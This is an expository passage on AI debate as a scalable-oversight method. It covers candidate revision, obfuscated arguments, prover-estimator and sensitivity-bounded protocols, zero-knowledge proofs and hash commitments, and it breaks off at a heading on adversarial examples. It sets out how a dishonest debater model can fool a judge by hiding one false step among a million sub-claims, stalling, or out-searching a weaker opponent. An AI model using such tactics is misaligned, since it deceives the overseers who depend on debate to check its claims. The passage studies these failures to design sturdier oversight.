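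If the defender knows F, it can find such a day by trying day 0, then F(0), then F(F(0)), and so on. With three tickets on day 0, one of the first four days in this sequence must survive. Suppose the counts are 3, 2, 2, 0, and then 1 on every later day. Against the rule "name the next day", day 0 fails and day 1 survives, because days 1 and 2 both have two tickets. Against the rule "name the day after next", days 0 and 2 fail and day 4 survives, because days 4 and 6 both have one. In both cases, the defender never tries day 3, which has the lowest count.

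(A day that survives the rule "name the next day" is a stalled day, so the claim about stalled days is a special case.)

In classical logic, Kreisel's version is equivalent to the original claim. If no day had the lowest count, then for every day there would be another with a lower count, and a rule that always named such a day would refute every candidate. But the two versions differ in what the defender must compute. The original claim requires a day that survives every objection, and no program can always find one. In Kreisel's version, the defender sees the opponent's rule first and only needs a day that survives that rule, which a program can find.

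Kreisel proved that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has such an interpretation, in which the defender's choices can be computed from the opponent's rules. His proof was complicated, but in *On Herbrand's Theorem* Buss derives results of this kind directly from Herbrand's original theorem, which is more general than the version that yields a list of candidates.

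This matters for AI debate even if the rules don't let the defender revise its candidate. A language model with fixed sampling settings comes close to following a fixed rule when it replies. If the defender is a copy of the opponent's model, it could predict the opponent's objection to each candidate and submit one that survives. The judge would see a single candidate and a failed objection, just as under the witness rule, and could not tell from the transcript whether the defender had found a witness or had only predicted its opponent.

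### Winning a false claim by persistence

A defender who can keep changing its candidate may also defeat a weaker opponent, even when its claim is false. Coquand gives an example based on work by Sergei Soloviev. The Ackermann function A eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, which is roughly any function a program can compute if it fixes the length of each loop before starting it. Suppose the defender claims that for some x, no number is larger than A(x). This is false, since A(x) + 1 is larger. But if the opponent can use only primitive recursive methods, the defender can try x = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the opponent names a number no larger than A(x).

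In an example due to Berardi, the opponent loses because it examines too little of what the defender shows it. The defender claims that an endless row of switches can be set so that every switch is off and at least one is on. To test a setting, the opponent names a switch, and the defender has to show that this switch is off and another is on. The claim contradicts itself, and the opponent can refute it by naming a switch that is on.

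But suppose the opponent examines only the first 1,000 switches before naming one of them. The defender starts with every switch on. Each time the opponent objects, the defender turns off one more switch, starting from the left. After at most 1,000 changes, every switch the opponent can name is off, and the defender points to switch 1,001, which is on. Coquand concludes that, in general, the stronger of two unequal players can lead the other to believe something false.

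### Revision and evasion

Letting the defender change its candidate seems to conflict with what researchers learned from human debates. In Barnes and colleagues' early debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and stalled. The later rules hold debaters to their earlier statements, partly through cross-examination of copies. An honest defender in the debate about the log could fail this test, because a copy from before the first objection would name day 0, while the current defender names day 90.

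The debater in the iceberg example changed the meaning of a phrase so that each half of its argument looked true, whereas the defender in the log debate keeps its claim and the meaning of its words, and openly gives up a candidate in response to a particular objection.

The rules can make this difference visible by having the defender present day 0 as a candidate without asserting that it has the lowest count. A copy from the start of the debate, asked whether day 0 has the lowest count, should then say that it doesn't know. The current defender will say no, because day 12 has a lower count. These answers are consistent because the defender has learned about day 12 since the debate began. The opponent can still catch a defender whose copies disagree about what counts as an open ticket or how to choose the next candidate.

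Barnes and colleagues' rules already allow some revision, since a debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of its argument. For human debaters, who can't be copied, they also proposed "good-faith backtracking". If a debater gives an unexpected answer in cross-examination, the debate returns to the round in question, the debater confirms the answer, and both sides continue from there. This gives the second chance to the questioner, who can now choose different moves, whereas Coquand's game gives it to the defender. Barnes and colleagues warned that a debater who expected to lose could keep backtracking to stall the debate, so the method depends on good faith, which an overseer can't assume in a model trained to win.

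### What a rule for revision would need

AI debate researchers do not seem to have tested a rule that lets the defender revise its candidate, so this part is analysis.

The defender should declare a limit on how many times it can change its candidate. Some versions of Lorenzen's dialogues have a similar rule, in which each player announces at the start how often it may repeat an attack or a defence. This keeps every game finite (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dialogical Logic*, 2022). A limit of two answers is enough to defend "A or not A" under the classical rules. The defender in the drinker debate also needs two candidates.

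A low limit on the number of candidates protects the judge when the opponent makes mistakes. Suppose the opponent overlooks the flaw in a bad candidate 5% of the time, independently for each candidate. A defender of a false claim then wins 5% of the time with one candidate, about 19% of the time with four, and almost always with 100.

In the log debate, the limit on the number of candidates can be set only after the judge has read the first candidate's count. If the first candidate is day 0 and it has 5,000 open tickets, the defender might need 5,001 candidates. The defender can avoid needing so many by reading part of the log beforehand and starting with the day that has the lowest count it has found.

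The defender should also state a measure that must fall with each change, so that the judge can see progress. In the log debate, the measure is the number of open tickets. A countdown of remaining attempts would not show progress, because it also falls when the defender is guessing.

Some measures guarantee that the defender will eventually stop changing its candidate, but don't limit the number of changes in advance. Suppose the defender claims that among the days with the fewest open tickets, one has the fewest unread messages. Its first candidate, day 0, has three tickets and ten messages. The opponent finds a day with two tickets and 5,000 messages, which is better because it has fewer tickets. The number of messages could now fall thousands of times before the number of tickets falls again. Nobody could have worked out a limit on the changes from day 0, so imposing a strict one might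 defeat an honest defender.

If neither debater can be sure of the limit, the judge might blame whichever one prolongs the debate. Coquand reports a theorem by Berardi that when both debaters can change their minds and a debate never ends, exactly one of them is responsible. But the proof is classical and concerns the whole infinite debate, so it gives a judge with a finite transcript no obvious way to tell which one.

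Finally, the judge needs a record of withdrawn candidates, the objections that defeated them and the conclusions that depended on them. Suppose the defender argues that the desk always has at least three open tickets because day 0 has the lowest count. If it then switches to day 12, it must also withdraw that conclusion, and the opponent can quote the record if it doesn't. For a claim that needs only simple backtracking, the rules can forbid the defender from reusing a withdrawn candidate. In the debate about whether the count has an upper limit, the defender has to return to an abandoned position, so the record should show what new information allowed the return.

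The scoring matters as well if somebody wants to use the final candidate. Suppose the claim is that there is a shortest program that passes a set of tests. The defender submits one with 40 lines, and the opponent may reply with a shorter one. The claim is true, so an opponent who cares only about winning has no reason to look for shorter programs. The overseer could give it a reason by rewarding it for each change it forces. Even then, the last program would only be the shortest these two debaters had found.

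This is harder when comparisons depend on human judgement. Suppose the claim is that one of three drafts is at least as clear as each of the others. A reader finds draft B clearer than A, C clearer than B, and A clearer than C. The claim is false, but if switches weren't recorded, the defender might cycle through the drafts until the opponent gave up. With a record, the judge would see the defender return to A after the reader had preferred B.

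## False steps the opponent cannot locate

Apart from sum-check and random hashing, the rules described so far need an opponent who can find a false step when there is one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest human debaters could often prevent the opponent from finding the false step by using "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that some step is false but neither can feasibly locate it. The honest opponent can only reply that each step is probably true and that one of them must be false. A judge who checks steps at random will almost always find a true one.

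The problem of false steps the opponent cannot locate arises when the full argument is too long to write out and the debaters expand only one branch of it. The witness rule avoids this problem by making the defender write out every step, so the opponent can check them all.

### Two arguments about a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater claims that it has a prime factor smaller than itself but can't name one. A test that takes a computer only moments can show that such a factor exists. If 91 were prime, for example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't show that they are 7 and 13.

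The dishonest debater picks a number X and answers that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none at or above X. Whichever range the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater splits it again, as in the earlier example about binary strings. An honest debater who always knew which range to attack could factor the number.

The honest debater can say that one of the two lines must be false because the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can also say that one of the lines in the proof of the test's reliability must be false, though nobody knows which. In both arguments, the judge finds one step after another correct.

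Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that people can find mistakes in a short proof but can't find factors of large numbers. They saw no such difference in their physics questions, where a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

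### One false statement among a million

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic, which works roughly as follows. To defend a false statement S, the debater picks a statement B that neither side can settle and asserts two things:

- if B is true, then S is true;
- if the line above is true, then S is true.

Together, the two lines imply S. Since S is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The debater then defends each line the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 statements, and exactly one is false. In English, the debater would choose sub-claims that sound natural, are probably true if its answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong.

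Long counting proofs are good places to hide a false step. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 is a count, which claims that each range contains zero factors and adds up the zeros. The sub-claims of a count all have the same form, so the wording doesn't reveal which one is false. The exact total depends on every sub-claim, and checking just one may require a long search.

The opponent may even know that a step is false only from a pigeonhole argument. Suppose the defender claims that a compression program shortens every 200-bit file and can restore each one. The opponent knows this is impossible, as with the 20-bit files. But the program could fail on only one of the 2²⁰⁰ files, and scramble the files so that this one is infeasible to find.

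Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Two later protocols require robustness.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer can't name a faulty line but can estimate how likely each part is to be wrong, and the opponent in the paper's protocol has the same job.

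1. The defender breaks its claim into q sub-claims.
2. The opponent states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. This also gives a probability for each sub-claim.
3. A random draw from the opponent's probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the main claim. The defender gains points if the result differs from the probability the opponent gave the main claim earlier, provided that the defender predicted the direction of the error.
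4. The defender picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the defender lists ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The defender will most likely pick a true sub-claim, so the opponent's probability will be only 10 percentage points too low. If the defender hides its error among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the opponent will be off by about one point. The defender therefore earns very little.

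This fails if the defender knows where the false step is. The defender can pick that sub-claim, say the opponent's 90% is too high, and collect a large reward for exposing its own mistake. In the discussion under the post, Irving says the debaters need to be the same or similar models, because a much stronger defender could use knowledge the opponent lacks.

A dishonest opponent can also cast doubt on an honest argument. If a conclusion needs all ten sub-claims and all ten are true, the opponent can still say that one of them is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 points off on any sub-claim. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be ρ-stable. This means that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most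 ρ × ε, however the errors are related. For ten sub-claims that are all needed, ρ is 10. (The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

An honest defender that has a ρ-stable argument with d levels and can answer every sub-claim is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the opponent does. For any defender strategy, some opponent can limit the average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the defender answers correctly. Against that opponent, a defender that is wrong on 20% of questions earns at most about 80% of what it could earn by always being right.

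This second limit is an average over many questions. It gives a model in training an incentive to answer correctly, but the score of a single debate doesn't reliably show who was right. The limit also holds for unstable arguments, so a dishonest defender gains nothing by making its argument unstable.

The opponent has to give a probability for every combination of answers, so the size of its computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁹⁰ for 100, so a long count would have to be broken into small groups over many levels.

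### Rejecting an argument that is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent's probabilities with a simpler task. At each level, the defender breaks the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. After d levels, the judge checks a single answer.

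Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the defender says two-thirds of the papers do, the opponent picks one of those at random. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must have been misreported, which is at least a quarter of those the opponent picks from. But if the defender says exactly 50 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can reject that argument without checking any papers.

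The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a group of sub-claims with the property that reversing the defender's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear limits:

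maximise the sum of all w(B), such that for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here, the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t(i) of zero or more:

minimise the sum of all t(i), such that for each sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

The two programs have the same optimal value. The opponent solves the second one and picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

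If the defender's conclusion is false, the defender's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The next level then starts from a false claim, and the same reasoning applies. Over d levels, the defender loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

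With ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance that one repetition catches a false claim is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions catch it 99% of the time. With 99 papers at each level, the full tree would have about 9.5 billion answers at the bottom.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee needs an opponent suited to the particular defender. The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. The two protocols cover the same arguments, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

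Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. However a checker spreads its questions, it is likely to miss some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion. The checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, five levels and 99% reliability, that is 1,004 questions. This total includes the opponent's questions, so the limit also applies to protocols in which the judge asks only one.

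### Slack in a counting argument

Li and colleagues don't apply their measure to pigeonhole arguments, but its value follows from their definition. Suppose the defender asserts m sub-claims, and the conclusion needs at least k of them to be true. The argument then fails only if at least m − k + 1 of them are false, so each sensitive block contains at least that many. Giving each asserted sub-claim a weight of 1/(m − k + 1) satisfies the second linear program, with a total of

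m/(m − k + 1).

Giving equal weight to every block of exactly m − k + 1 asserted sub-claims produces the same total in the first program, so this is the exact value. It agrees with both of the paper's examples. If all n sub-claims are needed, m and k both equal n, and the value is n. If two-thirds of a large number of papers support a claim that needs a majority, the value is (2/3)/(1/6) = 4.

A pigeonhole argument with N objects and M places has one sub-claim for each object, that the object goes to a listed place. The argument needs M + 1 of these sub-claims to be true, so the value is N/(N − M).

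| Argument | Asserted | Needed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support a claim | 66 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 101 objects in 100 places | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 200 objects in 100 places | 200 | 101 | 2 |
| A program shortens every 20-bit file | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The sensitivity is 1 divided by the share of sub-claims that would have to be false for the argument to fail, so an argument with more slack has lower sensitivity. With 200 objects and 100 places, the argument fails only if at least 100 objects don't go to listed places. If it does fail, checking one object at random has at least a 50% chance of finding one of these exceptions, and seven random checks raise the chance to more than 99%. With 101 objects, a single exception defeats the argument, and the opponent may have to check every object to find it.

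A defender with too little slack can often get more by adding objects. For example, using 732 people instead of 367 lowers the sensitivity from 367 to 2. Splitting a fragile argument into smaller pieces doesn't help. If 1,024 steps are all needed, the defender can arrange them in ten levels of two, so that the sensitivity at each level is only 2, but the sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 again. The splitting debate for 40-bit strings likewise has a sensitivity of 2 at each of its 40 levels, and these multiply to 2⁴⁰, the same 1.1 trillion that made guessing hopeless.

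An argument with a large numerical margin can still have a high sensitivity. In the Ramsey example with 32 people, the chances of the 64.5 million bad events add up to only about 3.7 in a million. Suppose the defender asserts each of these chances as a separate sub-claim. If one sub-claim is false, that event could have a chance of 1, which would bring the sum to at least 1, so the sensitivity is 64.5 million. In a pigeonhole argument, by contrast, each false sub-claim removes only one object. The defender can fix the Ramsey argument by proving one general statement about all groups of ten.

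The robust computations of Chen and colleagues are a special case of low-sensitivity computations. If a result can't change unless more than 1% of the answers change, its sensitivity is at most 100.

### "I searched and found none"

A debater that can't name a witness or a false step may say that it searched and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if one existed.

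Suppose a judge tests a program on 300 random inputs and none of them crashes it. If 1% of inputs caused a crash, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test is fairly good evidence that the crash rate is below 1%. But if only one input in 2¹²⁸ causes a crash, the chance that 300 tests would find it is less than 1 in 10³⁶. The judge would expect clean results whether or not that input existed, so they are no evidence either way.

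Hashing a billion random messages with SHA-256 without finding a collision is equally uninformative. The pigeonhole argument proves that collisions exist, but if the hashes behave like random strings, the chance of finding one in this search is about 4 in 10⁶⁰.

The judge should draw the samples, because a debater who hopes to find nothing can search where it expects nothing to be.

How much a judge learns from an opponent's failure to find a false step depends on how thorough the search was. If the opponent has read all five lines of a proof and found no fault, the judge has good reason to trust the proof, but the judge learns almost nothing if the opponent has looked for a factor of RSA-2048 in a few billion places. In many searches, such as a search for the best design, extra work produces gradually better answers, so the judge can give one debater more computing power and see whether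 the answer changes. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that factoring shows no such gradual improvement, because there is a very wide gap between finding nothing and finding a factor.

The post suggests testing whether a debater can answer the questions its argument depends on. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two secret primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the dishonest debater. If the copy claims there is no factor in a range that does contain one, the opponent reveals the factor and wins.

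This requires questions that have planted answers but look like the real questions, which isn't always possible. If the task is to find a string with a given fingerprint, the opponent can choose the string first and then compute its fingerprint. It can't do this if the fingerprint has to be all zeros, because it would then have to find such a string itself. Another commenter notes that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply concedes that this would count against the debater only if the judge knew that the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody yet knows how to make that assumption precise.

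A judge could also plant errors to measure how well an opponent searches. Suppose the opponent finds 90 of 100 errors planted in similar proofs, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the real proof has an error. If the opponent then finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but a dishonest defender would try to make them harder to find.

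### Exact proofs that lose under these rules

Under either protocol, a defender can lose with a correct proof. If the limit on sensitivity is 10, the defender can't use the argument about 367 people and 366 birthdays, even though every line is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, since their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. Li and colleagues add that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements.

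That is reasonable for the 99 papers, where a few will probably be misjudged. It is less convincing for mathematics, where a proof normally needs every step. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including mathematical proofs of this kind. She also says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, because the difficulty there was recognising honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

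Raising the limit requires more checks. With ρ = 367 and one level, the birthday argument is acceptable, and checking all 367 people settles it. Five levels of equally fragile arguments would need trillions of checks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones. In a pigeonhole argument, Lean could check the general principle and the comparison of sizes, however fragile they are. If a person has to judge whether each object belongs in the count, those judgements still need room for error.

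Brown-Cohen and Irving's post says that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But the post predates the correction to the definition of stability, so this result may not hold under the corrected definition. The judge would also need some reason to believe the evidence is independent.

The lower bound doesn't apply to protocols that can use more than human verdicts. Sum-check, for example, exposes errors algebraically, though it doesn't work when people decide what belongs in the count. Irving says in the comments that extending a problem algebraically in this way would always produce plenty of independent evidence, but that the defender would also have to know the answers to the new questions.

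Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. A debater who understands primality tests can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about them is correct, so a long proof built from such lemmas deserves more trust than an equally long list of ranges said to contain no factors. A protocol that made this distinction could accept some large and fragile proofs that the current rules reject, but nobody has found such a protocol yet.

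## Existence certified while the instance is withheld

Under the witness rule, a company with a secret molecule can win a debate about it only by disclosing the molecule's structure. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the judge that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

### Proving that a colouring exists without showing it

Suppose a map has 40 borders between regions. The defender claims that three colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. It has such a colouring but keeps it secret.

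1. The defender swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning every red region blue and every blue region red, and then covers the whole map.
2. The judge picks a border at random.
3. The defender uncovers the regions on either side, and the judge checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a fresh swap each time.

If no valid colouring exists, every colouring breaks the rule at at least one border, so the judge has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching the defender in each round. A defender making a false claim passes 400 rounds about once in 25,000 attempts. If the claim is true, the judge sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round. The judge could have produced those without the defender's help, so it learns nothing about the colouring.

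The rounds also show that the defender has a colouring. Suppose somebody could restart the defender from the moment it covered the map and ask about a different border each time. After 40 restarts they would have seen the colours on both sides of every border, so a defender who could pass every test must already hold a valid colouring. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge.

A non-constructive proof that something exists doesn't establish that the prover knows an instance of it. Anyone can prove that SHA-256 has collisions, but a proof of knowledge of a collision would be news, because it would mean somebody had found one.

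An overseer who runs an AI defender could actually perform the restarts by saving its state after it covers the map and running copies from that point, as in cross-examination. Zero knowledge therefore protects the secret from outsiders, but not from whoever controls the model.

### When the check needs a laboratory

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, zero-knowledge proofs are possible for every claim whose witness a computer can check efficiently. But checking the molecule requires a laboratory test, which is a black box. Chiesa and colleagues proved in October 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs do not extend to all claims whose checking involves a black box.

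The counterexample uses the introduction's table of random bits, which has 2ᵐ rows and m columns, and the claim that some row is all zeros. The table is meant as a simplified version of drug discovery. Each row is a molecule, labelled by its structure, and each column is a test, with a zero for a pass. The judge has to submit a molecule's label to ask for a test result.

Suppose some protocol lets an honest defender who knows an all-zero row convince the judge. A cheating defender can then pick a row at random, change it to all zeros in a copy of the table, and run the honest defender's program on that copy. Here is an example with m = 3.

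| Row label | Real table | Doctored table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 101 |
| 001 | 011 | 011 |
| 010 | 110 | 110 |
| 011 | 001 | 001 |
| 100 | 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 010 | **000** |
| 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 111 | 011 | 011 |

The real table has no all-zero row, so the judge must reject the claim. With the doctored table, the claim would be true and the judge would have to accept it. The program sends the same messages either way, and the tables differ only in row 101. A judge who never reads that row sees the same evidence in both cases and gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. A reliable judge must therefore read row 101 when the claim is true, and to do that the judge needs the row's label, which is the witness.

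The judge could read the whole table if it had eight rows, but with 2¹⁰⁰ rows it can't feasibly find the right one unless the defender's messages reveal the label.

If the protocol errs at most 1% of the time in each direction, the inequality Chiesa and colleagues prove implies that the judge learns the label for at least 94% of the tables with exactly one all-zero row. Giving the judge much more time than the full check takes doesn't help, and neither does a weaker privacy standard that lets the judge learn anything short of a complete witness.

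### Why an opponent does not help

Adding an opponent lets the judge check long black-box computations efficiently, but it doesn't make them private. If both debaters know the witness, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge.

Even if only the defender knows the witness, the opponent and the judge might share everything they see, so the witness has to stay hidden from the two of them together. Chiesa and colleagues therefore treat the pair as a single judge who runs the opponent's program internally. This combined judge faces one defender, so the argument about the two tables applies again, and the opponent or the judge must read the all-zero row.

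This requires an honest opponent who runs in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover opponents with unlimited computing power, but such an opponent could find the row by searching the table.

The single-prover protocol for robust computations doesn't solve the problem either, because a single spot check by the judge can reveal a molecule's whole structure.

### Signed answers

The judge has to read the row only because it can't otherwise tell whether the defender is reporting the results truthfully. Chiesa and colleagues solve this by having the laboratory sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with the matching public key.

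1. The defender has the laboratory test the molecule. Each result comes with a signature that covers both the question and the answer.
2. The defender keeps the questions, answers and signatures secret.
3. It gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule and a signed record, that the molecule passes the full check with the recorded answers, and that every signature is valid.

The defender could convince the judge by handing over the record, but the questions in it would reveal the molecule. Step 3 avoids this disclosure and needs no further tests, because checking a signature is an ordinary computation. The judge contacts the laboratory only to get its public key.

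To prove a false claim, the defender would have to forge a signature or defeat the zero-knowledge proof. In the published construction, a cheating defender may pass one run of that proof up to about three-quarters of the time. Over 128 runs, the chance of passing them all falls to about 1 in 10¹⁶. The judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the length of the full check. The construction assumes that nobody can feasibly find collisions in a suitable hash function.

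The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the judge has to trust it to sign only genuine results and guard its key. In the example of the employee who wants to work at heights, a physician would sign each judgement about the medical records. The public claim also has to identify whose records they are, or the employee could use a healthy colleague's.

Chiesa and colleagues offer signed answers as an alternative to debate, even when nothing is secret. The judge then needs a trustworthy signer, but not an honest opponent or a robust computation.

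### Claims that need no row

The table argument works because the truth of the claim can depend on a single row. Many existence claims don't have this dependence. For example, if a black box maps 257-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs, two different inputs must give the same output, whatever the box contains. A defender can't cheat as before, because that would require a box for which the claim is false, and no such box exists. The judge can therefore accept the claim without querying the box.

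An all-zero row, by contrast, is not guaranteed to exist. Random tables have one such row on average, and about 37% of them have none. Changing a single bit can remove the only all-zero row, and no one could detect the change from the other rows.

Now suppose the company drops ten of the m tests. On average, 1,024 rows pass the remaining tests, and the chance that a random table has no such row falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. The judge can be practically certain that such a row exists without reading any rows. With m = 100, finding one would still take about 10²⁷ attempts. The two-table argument no longer works because it needs a table for which the claim is false, and such tables almost never occur.

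This certainty depends on the table being random. Real test results aren't independent coin tosses, so a company would have to support its count in another way. It could use random hashing to certify that many molecules pass, but it would have to show some of them.

A defender without an instance therefore needs either a structural reason that applies to every possible black box or a count with a wide margin for error. If it has neither, the judge or a signer the judge trusts has to see the row.

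### Google's withheld circuits

In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than earlier estimates suggested. They had designed quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for the computer to carry out, but kept them secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that this let others verify the claim without getting "a roadmap for bad actors".

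According to Symbolic Software (2026), the proof showed outsiders that its authors had a circuit of the claimed size that gave correct outputs on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) adds that the circuit performs one critical step of the attack. The proof didn't cover the whole attack or show that the circuit is correct on every input.

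A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 random tests less than once in 10³⁹ times. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but Trail of Bits says such rare failures matter little for this attack. The Fiat-Shamir method computed the test inputs from a fingerprint of the circuit so that the prover couldn't choose them. A prover could still make trivial changes to a bad circuit until it got favourable inputs. If the circuit failed on 1 input in 1,000, this would take about 8,300 attempts on average.

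Outsiders also had to trust the program that tested the circuit. Trail of Bits found bugs in it that let them produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Google has since fixed the bugs.

Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits two months later with resource requirements similar to those of the withheld circuits. Gidney, who helped design the withheld circuits, says the key ideas were already in his team's earlier papers. He also argues that knowing a solution exists can make a problem easier to solve, and that announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem. He now thinks publishing openly would be better.

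Google's proof showed that somebody had found a circuit, so other researchers had reason to think that they could find one too. The pigeonhole proof that SHA-256 collisions exist doesn't give them similar reason to expect to find a collision.

### Anthropic's published hashes

A hash commitment is a simpler way to withhold a result. A person publishes the fingerprint of a document now and releases the document later. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to check that the document hasn't changed. The person could cheat only by finding a collision.

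The fingerprint hides the document only if nobody can guess the text. In an electronic version of the map example, hashing the word "red" would not hide a region's colour, because the judge could hash all three colours and compare. Adding a long random string to the word before hashing it prevents this.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. It published commitments to undisclosed findings in an announcement on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, an entry shows only a fingerprint and a date. The project's name appears after the flaw's confidentiality period ends.

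Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each fingerprint covers a document that gives a description of the finding, its location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. When Anthropic releases the document, an outsider can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and then check whether the flaw is real.

Until then, the fingerprint is no evidence that a flaw exists, since anyone can hash a blank page. Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. For findings that are still secret, outsiders have to trust Anthropic and the firms. A zero-knowledge proof would be much stronger evidence because it would let outsiders check the property itself.

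Somebody could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules make this easier to notice because they forbid removing a fingerprint from the ledger. Withdrawn and duplicate findings stay there with a label, so the ledger has more entries than there are distinct flaws.

The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed a fingerprint or first listed it. To prove that a fingerprint was public by a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved by then. There is at least an outside record of an early total. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public mailing list on 23 May, quoted the page's total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. By 2 November, the total was 5,087.

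## Concentration of measure and failures that must exist

Anthropic's ledger lists flaws that somebody has found. A defender may also want to show that a model fails on inputs nobody has examined. One argument for this uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. If the set of inputs on which a model fails is not very small, almost every input in such a space is close to a failure, though the argument doesn't show where that failure is.

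Researchers call these nearby failures adversarial examples. The best-known ones are photographs that an image classifier mislabels only after a change too small for people to notice.

### The argument for yes-or-no features

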